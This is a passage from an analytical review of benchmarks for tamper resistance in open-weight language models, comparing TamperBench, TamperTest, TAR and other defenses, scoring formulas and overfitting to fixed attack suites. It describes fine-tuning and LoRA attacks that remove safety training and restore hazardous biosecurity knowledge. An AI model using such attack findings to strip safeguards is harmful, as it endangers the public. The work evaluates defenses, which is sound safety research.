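Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This gave them 21 defended models, separate from the 21 models in the main experiment, and they ran the same attacks and settings search on each. The seven defenses were Booster, Triplet, TAR and four others:

- CTRL, which trains the model on questions and answers rewritten to be more predictable;
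- T-Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, in the layers most relevant to safety;
- RSN-Tune, which trains only those neurons that respond to harmful requests and are not important for general tasks;
- SDD, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful training also damages its general abilities.

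None of the defenses resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. With Booster, Triplet, RSN-Tune and SDD, the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the two Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, and malicious attacks still produced average scores of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

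Testing the released TAR checkpoint could not have revealed that last result, because the checkpoint covers only one base model. On that model, the rebuilt TAR was weaker than the released one. The released checkpoint's highest score was 0.76, so its average was at most that, compared with 0.79 for the rebuild. The real gap is probably larger, since the second grader gave the released checkpoint an average of only 0.41.

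The two may be different kinds of TAR model. Tamirisa and colleagues trained some versions to lack hazardous knowledge and another to refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues call the checkpoint they tested "Llama-3-8B-TAR" without specifying which version it was.

### How faithful the rebuilds were

Hossain and colleagues checked each rebuild before using it.

| Defense | Check | Result |
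|---|---|---|
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B | StrongREJECT score fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| TAR | Five attacks from the TAR paper on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |
| Triplet | Prompt-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success rate fell from 15% to 5% |
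| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on data that was 10% harmful | 7% harmful answers, compared with 15% in the original paper |
| SDD | Repeat of an experiment from the original paper | Resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples, but the figures did not match exactly |
| RSN-Tune | Benign fine-tuning | No sign of an effect |

These checks vary in strength. The Triplet check used only prompts, so it provides little evidence about tampering. Most of the others used models outside the main comparison, and a defense that works on Llama 2 may need different settings on Qwen3. RSN-Tune also had no effect when Hossain and colleagues ran its inventors' code. An error in the rebuild is therefore a less likely explanation, but this result does not explain how the inventors got their published results.

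The main text states that the defended models used the default settings from the original papers, but the appendix describes two exceptions. Hossain and colleagues trained SDD at a learning rate of 2 × 10^-5, 40 times the SDD paper's 5 × 10^-7, because they found that the original rate had little effect. They trained CTRL for 5 passes through the data instead of the CTRL paper's 50, because 50 made the model forget too much. Both changes were meant to help the defenses, but the scores are for modified versions of SDD and CTRL.

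TAR comes in two versions with different simulated attackers. In the original, the attacker takes 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer. The T-Vaccine team's code contains its own version, which Hossain and colleagues call TAR-V. Its attacker takes a single step of plain gradient descent. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, models trained against longer attacks resisted tampering for longer. TAR-V is therefore probably the weaker defense, and a leaderboard should not list its score as TAR's.

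### What the inventors could object to

Suppose a defense with settings s turns a base model b into a defended model with resistance R(b, s). A rebuild with settings s₀ measures one value, and

R(b, s₀) ≤ max R(b, s) over all settings s.

Showing that a method fails on a base model would require showing that it fails with every choice of settings, just as proving a defense secure requires showing that every attack fails. A poor rebuild makes a defense look weaker than it is, while weak attacks have the opposite effect. An unsuccessful attack on a rebuild is better evidence for a method than a successful one is against it, provided that the model has kept its abilities.

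The inventors could also object that the comparison was uneven, because the attacker had 40 attempts with each fine-tuning attack while each defense had one. Hossain and colleagues later searched for better settings for Booster and TAR-V, but the settings they found helped only against a much weaker attack.

Some of the seven defenses were built for other purposes. RSN-Tune is meant to prevent accidental loss of safeguards, and Triplet is aimed at attacks on prompts and embeddings. T-Vaccine's developers measured general ability only after fine-tuning the model for a particular task, so they may never have intended it to be useful before that. A leaderboard can still show how such defenses do against deliberate tampering, but it should state what their developers claimed, so that readers don't take a low rank as refuting a claim the developers never made.

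A released checkpoint avoids most of these disputes. If an attack breaks it, the defense's developers cannot blame someone else's code. They can only argue that they could train a better checkpoint, which they are free to submit.

### The cost before any attack

Part of the released TAR checkpoint's loss on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 18% instead of about 45%, was a matter of format. In 22% of its responses, the model wrote out one of the options without the letter that the prompt had asked for, and the grading program counted these as wrong. The undefended model never did this. Hossain and colleagues then had a language model grade the responses by their content, and the score rose to 24%. (The main text attributes 8 points of the loss to format, but the regrading in the appendix supports only 6.)

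Most of the loss was therefore real. If the regrading changed only the responses without a letter, about 6 in 22 of those were correct (27%), compared with 18 in 78 of the others (23%). The model did about equally badly whether or not it followed the format. On other models, the two graders agreed closely enough that the choice between them made no real difference. A simple grader can work well for ordinary models but misjudge an unusual defense.

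Scores also depend on the prompt format. Qi and colleagues tested TAR's second biosecurity checkpoint with and without the marker that opens a text. Without it, the model scored 21.1% on programming problems and 24.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With it, both scores were close to zero. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, the model did better with the marker, scoring 5.3 compared with 2.3 without it. The marker changed the undefended model's BBH score by only 1.2 points. Qi and colleagues' main comparison reports the better result for each test, so its scores describe a model whose user knows which format to use for each task.

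Tamirisa and colleagues had reported some of the performance loss themselves. Accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the forbidden one fell by an average of 10.6 points across their three versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The refusal version's MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. They also showed how the loss depends on the weight training gives to tamper resistance relative to ordinary performance.

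| Biosecurity model | MMLU before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

By this measure, gaining most of the resistance lowered MMLU by 4.8 points, and gaining the last 4.7 points of resistance lowered it by another 7.8. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the higher weight for their final model. One method can produce a range of models, and an entry shows only one of them. The attack scores are averages from the inventors' own tests, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measurement of it.

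Another side effect appears only when people adapt the model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually also did badly on ordinary subjects. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but point out that an innocent user whose training data happens to include some forbidden material could also end up with a poor model.

The cause of a capability loss can also be unclear. The rebuilt CTRL model stayed about as helpful by CTRL's own measure, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy collapsed. It mostly repeated the answer to one of the sample questions in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues then trained a model on the same data mixture without CTRL's rewriting, and it failed in the same way. The data or the training settings therefore caused the failure, and CTRL's central idea may be harmless.

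### Rules for entries

Inventors should give the maintainers the exact weights, and the maintainers should publish a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. A hash would have shown which TAR model Hossain and colleagues tested. A corrected checkpoint should be a new entry, with the old one still listed. Changing the prompt format exposed the knowledge in TAR's first biosecurity checkpoint, and the second wrote nonsense about harmless biology, so one row could not describe both. If no checkpoint has been released, the maintainers can list a rebuild under a separate name, such as "SDD, rebuilt with a higher learning rate".

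The maintainers should run the same attacks, with the same number of trials, on the same base model without the defense. Without this comparison, readers could not tell that the rebuilt TAR's score of 0.79 was an improvement of only 0.06. If a defense involves ordinary training data, a second comparison model trained on that data without the defense would help explain any loss of ability, as it did for CTRL.

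Each entry should start with the model's general ability before tampering, next to its twin's. The maintainers could set the minimum ability proposed earlier at 90% of the twin's accuracy and list models below this threshold separately. The released TAR checkpoint would fall below it under either grader, as would CTRL and T-Vaccine on the Llama models. The released Triplet checkpoint would qualify, since it scored about as well as its twin.

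On MMLU, the TAR model with the lower weight kept 93% of the undefended model's accuracy, and the final one kept 81%. The rule would have given Tamirisa and colleagues a reason to submit the lower-weight version. But much of TAR's damage did not show up on multiple-choice questions, so the threshold should also apply to tests that require writing, such as programming and mathematics.

Inventors should choose the base model, the training settings and the prompt format. They should have to use the same format for all the ability tests, because choosing a format for each test would hide the kind of sensitivity that TAR showed. The attacker can use any format. If a defense is rebuilt, the maintainers should send its inventors the code and give them a fixed period, perhaps a month, to correct it or suggest better settings. This would have given the SDD and CTRL inventors a chance to comment on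 the changes.

The leaderboard's maintainers should run the attacks themselves, mark any result they have not verified and, like RobustBench, welcome outside tests with adaptive attacks. Rebuilt defenses need a second label that shows whether the inventors have confirmed the rebuild and whether the defense had its intended effect in a preliminary check. RSN-Tune would be labeled "effect not reproduced", which is more accurate than listing it as a working defense that attackers had broken. Inventors who disagree could supply a checkpoint, but they should not be able to veto an entry, because the leaderboard might then list only the defenses that did well.

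## Scoring: worst case or cost to recover

Once the suite has run, the maintainers have hundreds of measurements for each entry and must decide how to rank them all. They can rank entries by how harmful the model ends up, by how much work it takes to make it harmful, or by some kind of average. This choice can reverse the order of two defenses.

### Four scores

Let H(a, t) be a model's harmfulness after t steps of attack a, and U(a, t) its general ability at that point. Steps measure the attacker's cost here, but compute would also work. The suite has n attacks, each lasting T steps.

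With steps included, the formula for the worst-case score becomes

worst case = max H(a, t) over all attacks a and steps t ≤ T with U(a, t) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

The average over attacks gives every attack the same weight. If M(a) is the harmfulness that attack a achieves, then

average = [M(a₁) + M(a₂) + … + M(aₙ)] / n.

The cost to recover is the smallest number of steps in which any attack reaches a chosen harm threshold h:

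cost(h) = min t over all attacks a with H(a, t) ≥ h and U(a, t) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) comes from *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a testing toolkit presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. It combines a model's safety S(t) and its capability C(t), both between 0 and 1, over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

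A higher TRI is better. The TRI multiplies the two quantities, so a very low value of either one lowers the score. Dahlgren and Muhamed considered multiplying the areas under the two curves instead, but this would reward a model that is safe and capable only at different times. A model with perfect safety and no capability in the first half of an attack, and the reverse in the second half, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by that method, but its TRI is 0. The published scores are all below 1, so the formula's result was evidently divided by T, making the TRI an average over time.

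### Two defenses over 500 steps

Suppose that defense A holds a model's harmfulness at 0.05 for 300 steps, after which it jumps to 0.85. Defense B holds it at 0.05 for only 20 steps, but it then rises no higher than 0.60. Neither model loses any general ability. Over 500 steps, the average harmfulness is

A: (300 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.85) / 500 = 0.37,

B: (20 × 0.05 + 480 × 0.60) / 500 ≈ 0.58.

| Score | Defense A | Defense B | Better |
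|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.85 | 0.60 | B |
| Average over time | 0.37 | 0.58 | A |
| Steps to reach 0.5 | 300 | 20 | A |
| Steps to reach 0.7 | 300 | more than 500 | B |

The ranking of A and B by cost to recover depends on the threshold, and their ranking by average over time depends on the length of the test. If the attack continues at the same levels, the averages after T steps are 0.85 − 240/T for A and 0.60 − 11/T for B, which are equal at T = 916. Extending the test from 500 steps to 1,000 would therefore put B ahead, with an average of 0.59 to A's 0.61, even though neither defense had changed.

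The worst case suits an attacker who can train for as long as the test allows, check the results and keep the most harmful checkpoint. The cost to recover suits an attacker with a limited budget who will give up when it runs out. The average over time suits someone who stops at a random step without checking how harmful the model has become. A company adapting a model for its own product might do this, but a deliberate attacker would not. Defense A would protect every such company that trains for fewer than 300 steps.

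B is better than A against deliberate tampering. A's advantage is 280 steps, and Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. A delay is more useful if it forces the attacker to collect scarce data or spend many times as much.

Worst-case scores stop being informative when every defense fails. All 21 models in TamperBench's main experiment had worst-case scores above 0.74, and those scores do not show whether a model's defense failed after 16 steps or after 1,000. The cost to recover would still distinguish these models. Qi and colleagues allow that a defense may be of some value if it raises attackers' costs on average, even if it does nothing in the worst case.

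Failed runs add to the cost to recover. If a run of c steps reaches the threshold with probability p, an attacker who repeats it with new seeds needs 1/p runs on average, or c/p steps. A 1,000-step attack that works 20% of the time therefore takes 5,000 steps on average. The worst-case score counts the same attack in full as soon as one run succeeds.

### TAR's average over 28 attacks

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues summarized TAR's resistance by its average result against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues object that many of these attacks were nearly the same. In the biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 fine-tuned the model on the same collection of biology texts, with different settings such as learning rate, optimizer and batch size, so results from that one dataset made up 71% of the average. The other eight attacks used three other datasets. Two of the 28 attacks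 (7%) used LoRA, which both teams found could get past TAR.

A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose that the two LoRA attacks restore a model's accuracy on hazardous questions to 70% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the level of guessing. The average is

(2 × 70 + 26 × 25) / 28 ≈ 28%,

which looks like nearly complete resistance. An attacker who has read the results will use LoRA and get 70%.

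Qi and colleagues recommend that an average at least account for such clusters of similar attacks. In the example, averaging the LoRA attacks and the others separately, then averaging the two results, gives 47.5%. But this figure depends on how the clusters are chosen, and grouping the attacks by dataset would give a different one. The worst case avoids this problem, because adding a near-copy of an attack hardly changes the maximum. Qi and colleagues consider the worst case more important to emphasize for security.

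An average over attacks could help measure accidental tampering if the attacks resembled what ordinary users do. The 28 attacks in this suite don't resemble ordinary use, because they try to recover knowledge useful for biological weapons.

The average and the worst case can give very different impressions of a defense. In the early version of TamperBench, Triplet substantially lowered the average over malicious attacks but lowered the worst case by only 0.01, because at least one attack still worked almost as well as on the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.21 in the same version.

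Hossain and colleagues include the average because it reflects how much searching an attacker might need to do, but it is only a rough measure. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the attacks succeed completely and half fail, so an attacker choosing at random would need about two tries. It could also mean that every attack scores 0.5. The share of attacks that reach a stated threshold would measure the search more directly, but it would still leave out most of the searching, since each attack's result is already the best of up to 40 trials.

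### TamperTest's ranking

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, three of which had added defenses. They attacked each one by full fine-tuning on four kinds of data:

- scientific texts relevant to biosecurity;
- synthetic conversations about biology;
- the hazardous biology texts that accompany WMDP;
- harmless text, with a switch to hazardous text partway through.

Each attack lasted 500 steps, with tests at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety was the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model got wrong. Capability was its mean accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). Each benchmark was cut down to a fixed set of 100 questions.

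| Rank | Model | Added defense | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

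The attacks were fairly weak. Each one processed 4,000 examples (8 per step), a sixteenth as many as the largest attacks in the revised TAR paper. The main comparison used a single learning rate, and none of the attacks used LoRA. A model that did well in this test might still fail against TamperBench's searched attacks.

### Why TAR came last

TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76 in TamperBench, but it ranked below every undefended model in TamperTest. The results differ partly because TamperBench scored answers to harmful requests, while TamperTest scored biosecurity knowledge. The larger difference is in how the two toolkits treat lost ability.

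TamperBench's utility limit does not account for the capability that TAR destroyed before the attack, while the TRI includes this loss at every step. Over the attack, the TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability.

Multiplying safety by capability would also change TamperBench's result. If safety is 1 minus the worst-case score and capability is MMLU-Pro accuracy before the attack, the undefended model gets 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054 and the TAR model gets 0.24 × 0.18 = 0.043. With the more lenient grading that raised TAR's accuracy to 24%, the TAR model gets 0.058 and is ahead again. Its rank therefore depends on both the formula and the program that grades the multiple-choice answers.

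Grading probably affected TamperTest's results as well. A safety score of 0.917 means the TAR model got only 8.3% of the biosecurity questions right, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. Most likely, many of its replies contained no answer that the scoring program could recognize. TamperBench found this problem in 22% of the TAR model's responses. These replies count as safe on WMDP and as incapable on the other tests, although they show little about what the model knows.

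The paper also gives two values for TAR's overall score, 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text. The separate averages don show which is right. Their product is 0.132, but the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. TAR ranks last with either value, since the next-lowest model scored 0.194.

It is unclear whether the two toolkits tested the same TAR checkpoint. An example configuration in TamperTest's appendix lists the second biosecurity checkpoint, which Qi and colleagues used for most of their tests. Hossain and colleagues do not identify theirs. It may also have been a biosecurity model, since they compare its loss of ability with the fall in MMLU accuracy that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for that version, but they may have just quoted the best-known figure. If it was a biosecurity model, general damage may partly explain its lower StrongREJECT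 score, because vague or incoherent answers score low on StrongREJECT.

A third ranking has the same problem. LLM GAT, the Hugging Face page for Che and colleagues' models, gives each of eight unlearning methods an "unlearning score". RR has the highest, 0.96, and TAR the lowest, 0.09. But TAR resisted tampering better than RR. The best tampering attack restored WMDP accuracy to only 36% with TAR, compared with 66% with RR. The score evidently reflects how well a method removes knowledge and preserves ability before tampering. TAR scored badly because its rating for conversation had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12.

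### What the integral rewards

The TRI counts every wrong answer about biosecurity as safety, whatever the reason for it. A model that gets 45% of the questions right both before and after an attack has a safety score of 0.55 each time, even if it never had a safeguard and knows little biology. Such a model may well be less dangerous, but its score is not evidence of tamper resistance, because there was no safeguard for the attack to remove.

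Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-mini came first because of its high-quality synthetic training data, by analogy with the success of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. This is possible, but a general weakness in biology could produce the same TRI score.

The formula also favors models of middling ability. Suppose that an undefended model answers a share x of both the hazardous and the general questions correctly. Its score is then

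x × (1 − x),

which is highest at x = 0.5 and falls as the model becomes either better or worse. The general questions must have been easier than the hazardous ones for the leading models, since their scores exceed the maximum of 0.25 that this formula allows, but the same trade-off remains. It may explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored higher than both the smaller and the larger version. Dahlgren and Muhamed take this as a sign that tamper resistance is unrelated to size.

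This confusion can also affect measures of refusal. In the early version of TamperBench, tampered Qwen3 models that had received post-training (further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) were less harmful than those that had not. The post-trained models refused more often, but they also wrote worse answers when they complied.

The TRI also gives a defense credit for the general ability of a maliciously tampered model, even though that ability benefits the attacker. If an undefended model answers 70% of the hazardous questions and 60% of the general ones correctly after an attack, its score at that point is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. If a defense like SDD or SEAM works perfectly, so that harmful training ruins the model and it can only guess, the score is about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. The scores are almost equal, although only the first model is useful to the attacker. Under a utility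 limit, the ruined model would not count as a successful attack.

The TRI is better suited to accidental tampering, where the person training the model wants it to stay both safe and capable. For malicious attacks, a utility limit and a separate test of ability before the attack work better. Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight the two factors differently, as S(t)^p × C(t)^q, but any positive q still rewards leaving the attacker with a capable model.

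### Differences too small to rank

LAT scored 0.321, just ahead of the undefended Llama 3.1 model at 0.316, and Dahlgren and Muhamed describe it as outperforming that baseline. But when they changed the batch size from 8 to 4 on the undefended model, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292, a drop more than four times LAT's lead. The undefended model's score at a batch size of 8 also differs by 0.002 between the two experiments.

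Dahlgren and Muhamed consider the shift small because the scores of the eleven models range from 0.145 to 0.358. That is a fair argument when comparing the top of the table with the bottom, but it does not support ranking adjacent models, since seven of the ten gaps between them are smaller than 0.022. They also changed the batch size on only one model, which cannot show whether the order of the models would stay the same.

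The comparison also mixes two base models. All three defenses were applied to Llama 3, while the undefended 8-billion-parameter model was Llama 3.1. A difference of 0.005 could easily come from the base model. TamperBench treats the released LAT and RR checkpoints as defenses of refusal, and models rarely refuse WMDP questions. If TamperTest used the same kind of checkpoints, it measured behavior these defenses were not mainly designed to change.

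The small number of questions also adds uncertainty. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. At a capability of 0.6, this alone moves the TRI by 0.03. Asking the same questions six times during an attack does not average the error out, because a selection that happens to be easy is easy every time. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, since they all answered the same questions.

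Testing only every 100 steps also makes the area imprecise. For defense A in the example, the true average harmfulness is 0.37, but joining the test results with straight lines would give 0.29 if the test at step 300 came just before the jump and 0.45 if it came just after. Defense B's early failure would be even harder to measure, because a model that fails at step 5 looks the same at step 100 as one that fails at step 95.

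### Publishing the curve

Most of these scores are summaries of one curve, so the maintainers could publish the curve itself. For each cost c, it would show the most harmful result available to an attacker who spends no more than that:

K(c) = max H(a, t) over all attacks a and steps t costing at most c, within the utility limit.

This cost-to-recover curve can never fall. Dahlgren and Muhamed observed that models sometimes became temporarily safer during an attack, and they see this as a reason to measure throughout the attack. But an attacker who saves checkpoints can go back to a more harmful one, so a temporary gain in safety should not improve a defense's score.

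The worst-case score is the height of the curve at the largest permitted cost. The cost to recover is the cost at which the curve first reaches the threshold. The average over cost is the area under the curve divided by the largest permitted cost. If one defense's curve is lower than another's everywhere, it does at least as well on all three scores. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the better defense depends on the attacker, which a single rank doesn't show.

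Maintainers need more tests early in the attack to draw the curve accurately. Testing after 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 steps would take only two more tests than TamperTest's schedule and would catch defense B's failure by step 32. Maintainers should also include some attacks designed to be short. If the learning rate declines over a 512-step run, the checkpoint at step 64 may be less harmful than the result of a run designed to end there, and the curve would then make early recovery look harder than it is.

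TamperBench already has much of the data for a rough curve of harmfulness against attack length. Its search chooses among six lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, so the maintainers could plot the most harmful permitted trial at each length without any more training. But with 40 trials per attack, each length would get fewer than seven on average, and the search may run few trials at the short lengths, so some points would need extra trials.

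A leaderboard still needs a default order, and the worst-case score is the best choice for deliberate tampering. Each row could also give the number of steps needed to reach one or two fixed thresholds, along with the ability scores proposed earlier. If no attack reaches a threshold, the entry should give the limit tested, such as "more than 500 steps", since the true number is unknown. A separate curve for each class of attack would show whether only LoRA produces a bad result or every attack in the suite does.

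For the released TAR checkpoint, such a row would show both the lower worst-case score and the loss of general ability, so a developer could decide whether the protection was worth the damage. TAR's last place in TamperTest hides this protection, and its lower worst-case score in TamperBench does not by itself show the loss of ability.

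## Whether defenses overfit a fixed suite

The main objection to a standard suite is that developers, who can study its attacks in advance, will build defenses that stop those attacks and little else. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, which means doing well on the cases used during development and worse on new ones. Leaderboard scores would improve from year to year, but the models would be no harder for real attackers to tamper with.

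A bad result on a new attack does not prove overfitting, because the new attack may be stronger against every model. The comparison has to include the same model without the defense. If H₀(a) is the harmfulness of the undefended model after attack a, and H(a) that of the defended model, the benefit of the defense is

G(a) = H₀(a) − H(a).

A defense has overfitted the suite if G is large for the suite's attacks and much smaller for attacks the defense's developers did not use.

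### How a defense comes to fit the test

Some developers may game the suite deliberately. Tramèr and colleagues describe an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. The rescaling that Rosati and colleagues tried is close to such a defense, since it slowed an attack without removing any knowledge. A developer who knew the suite's learning rates could look for a scale at which all of them work badly. Searching over attack settings would make this harder but not impossible, since the search has limits too.

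Defenses can also overfit a suite unintentionally, because researchers tend to publish only their successes. Suppose researchers develop 100 defenses, of which 5 are robust and pass the suite. Of the other 95, one in ten, or about 9.5, also pass because some quirk happens to defeat the suite's attacks. If researchers publish only the defenses that pass, readers see 14.5 on average, and only about a third of those are robust.

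Developers may train a defense on the same attacks later used to test it. TAR is the clearest example. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks while training the biosecurity model. All six were full fine-tuning with the same optimizer and batch size, and they differed only in their data and in which of two learning rates they used. The 26 test attacks ran for 500 steps instead of 64. Apart from length, two were identical to simulated attacks, and 20 used a collection of biology texts that some simulated attacks had also used.

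Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. They take this as a sign that the method is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks. But TAR also resisted fine-tuning on a large collection of hazardous texts not used in its training better than earlier methods did. It was therefore more resistant to new data and longer attacks than to a new way of updating the weights.

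The version of TAR that refuses harmful requests had a stricter test in one respect, because all five test attacks used a different dataset from the attacks simulated in training. After these attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the model without TAR. That is 12% of the largest possible improvement. For the biosecurity model, average accuracy after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% without TAR, which is 78% of the possible improvement if guessing gets 25%. Overfitting may explain part of this difference, but refusal may also be harder to protect than a lack of knowledge.

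Training on a test attack is not always a form of cheating. Early versions of TAR failed against an attack that combined harmless and hazardous texts. Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, and accuracy after the two test attacks of this type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two targeted attacks account for less than a quarter of that gain:

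(2 × 29.0) / (26 × 9.7) ≈ 0.23.

On the other 24 attacks, accuracy fell by about 8 points on average, so the model had learned something more general than how to stop one attack. However, 29.7% is no longer evidence of how TAR would do against an attack it had not trained on.

### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers working on image classifiers first tried to solve this problem by asking developers to test their own defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018. By 2020, nearly all new defenses were. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen defenses that had also passed peer review at three leading conferences, and found a stronger attack on every one. They contacted all thirteen teams, and the twelve that replied all accepted the results.

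Tramèr and colleagues at first expected a defense by Yin and colleagues to hold because it looked so well tested. In this defense, an ordinary classifier chose a class for an image, and a separate detector for that class could then reject the image as suspicious. Yin and colleagues' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to fool the detectors, but it used some of the permitted change to the image on detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and fooled only the detector for that class, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

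Another case resembles TAR more closely. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it, and its inventors combined it with adversarial training. The model classified about 50% of the pictures correctly under their own attack, but only 32% under a better attack that averaged over the random choices. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% with the same type of network, so adding ME-Net made the model less robust. The model had learned to resist its training attack, but Tramèr and colleagues think that attack was probably too weak to prepare it for a strong one.

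An automatic suite would have exposed some of these failures. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious images.

RobustBench's later record is more encouraging. Stronger attacks have noticeably lowered few of its scores, though this is partly because its entry rules exclude some designs. A leaderboard for tamper resistance could have similar rules only if its maintainers could work out which designs to exclude.

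### Overfitting in defenses against tampering

The experiment in which Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weak attacker shows how a defense can come to fit a weak test. They also tuned TAR-V, used three base models, and proceeded in three stages:

1. They searched for the strongest version of a weakened LoRA attack on the undefended model.
2. They held that attack fixed and searched for the defense settings that best resisted it.
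3. They searched again for the strongest weakened attack and the strongest full attack on the resulting model.

The best result against the weakened attack was on Qwen3-8B, where Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and TAR-V lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. Undefended Qwen3-8B had scored 0.81 under harmful LoRA fine-tuning in the main experiment, so Booster's 0.49 benefit on that model seems to have disappeared completely.

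Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after. On a leaderboard that used only the weakened attack, the tuned defenses would have looked better on both tamper resistance and general ability.

In the third stage, Hossain and colleagues searched for new attack settings after tuning the defense, so the score of 0.07 means that Booster resisted a range of weak attacks, not just the one it was tuned on. It failed when the attacker could train for longer on more harmful data. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using a weak suite than against using a public one. Measuring the effect of making a suite public would require tuning defenses against the full suite and then testing them with equally strong attacks from outside it.

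Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, came closer to such a test. "Immunization" is their term for changing a model before release so that it resists learning a particular harmful capability. They took four immunization methods and changed one part of the expected attack at a time:

- the training data, which they replaced with other examples of the same capability or altered slightly;
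- the training settings, such as the learning rate;
- the starting weights, which they rescaled without changing what the model computes.

Li and colleagues compared each immunized model with the same model before immunization. Changes to the expected attack substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the immunized model learned the harmful capability nearly as well as the original. Some developers had tested a few variations on their own defenses and found that the protection held. For example, in its developers' tests, IMMA, a method for image generators, carried over from one fine-tuning technique to another. Li and colleagues argue that tests so close to the expected attack can hide overfitting.

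Most of these experiments used image generators and image classifiers. Only one of the four methods, CLAMP, was also tested on language models, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive for tamper resistance in them. The design would still suit a leaderboard well, because changing one component at a time shows what a defense depends on.

An attacker can also depart from the expected attack simply by training for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends an earlier evaluation from two defenses to six. It argues that the defenses erode because the attacker chooses the length of training after the model is released, when the developer can no longer change the defense. Kuo and colleagues (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both found that defenses against fine-tuning failed under types of attack they had not been tested on, which required fewer resources than fine-tuning.

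### Evidence that some attacks predict others

If different attacks exploit the same weaknesses, a defense that withstands a varied suite should withstand many other attacks. Che and colleagues found some support for this. They saved eight checkpoints during training with each of eight unlearning methods and added a TAR model released by the method's inventors, making 65 models in all. They ran eleven attacks on every model and recorded how much each attack increased accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

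A principal component analysis measured how much the eleven attacks had in common by finding a few combinations of them that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have accounted for only about 3/11, or 27%. The description of the analysis does not include any adjustment for the attacks' different strengths. The fine-tuning attacks had the largest effects and probably contributed most of the variation, so the 89% may be a poor measure of how predictable the weaker attacks are.

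Che and colleagues also tested prediction more directly, using the five prompt-based attacks as stand-ins for attacks a tester has not foreseen. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full) raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt-based attack. Adding tampering attacks to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt-based result also raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

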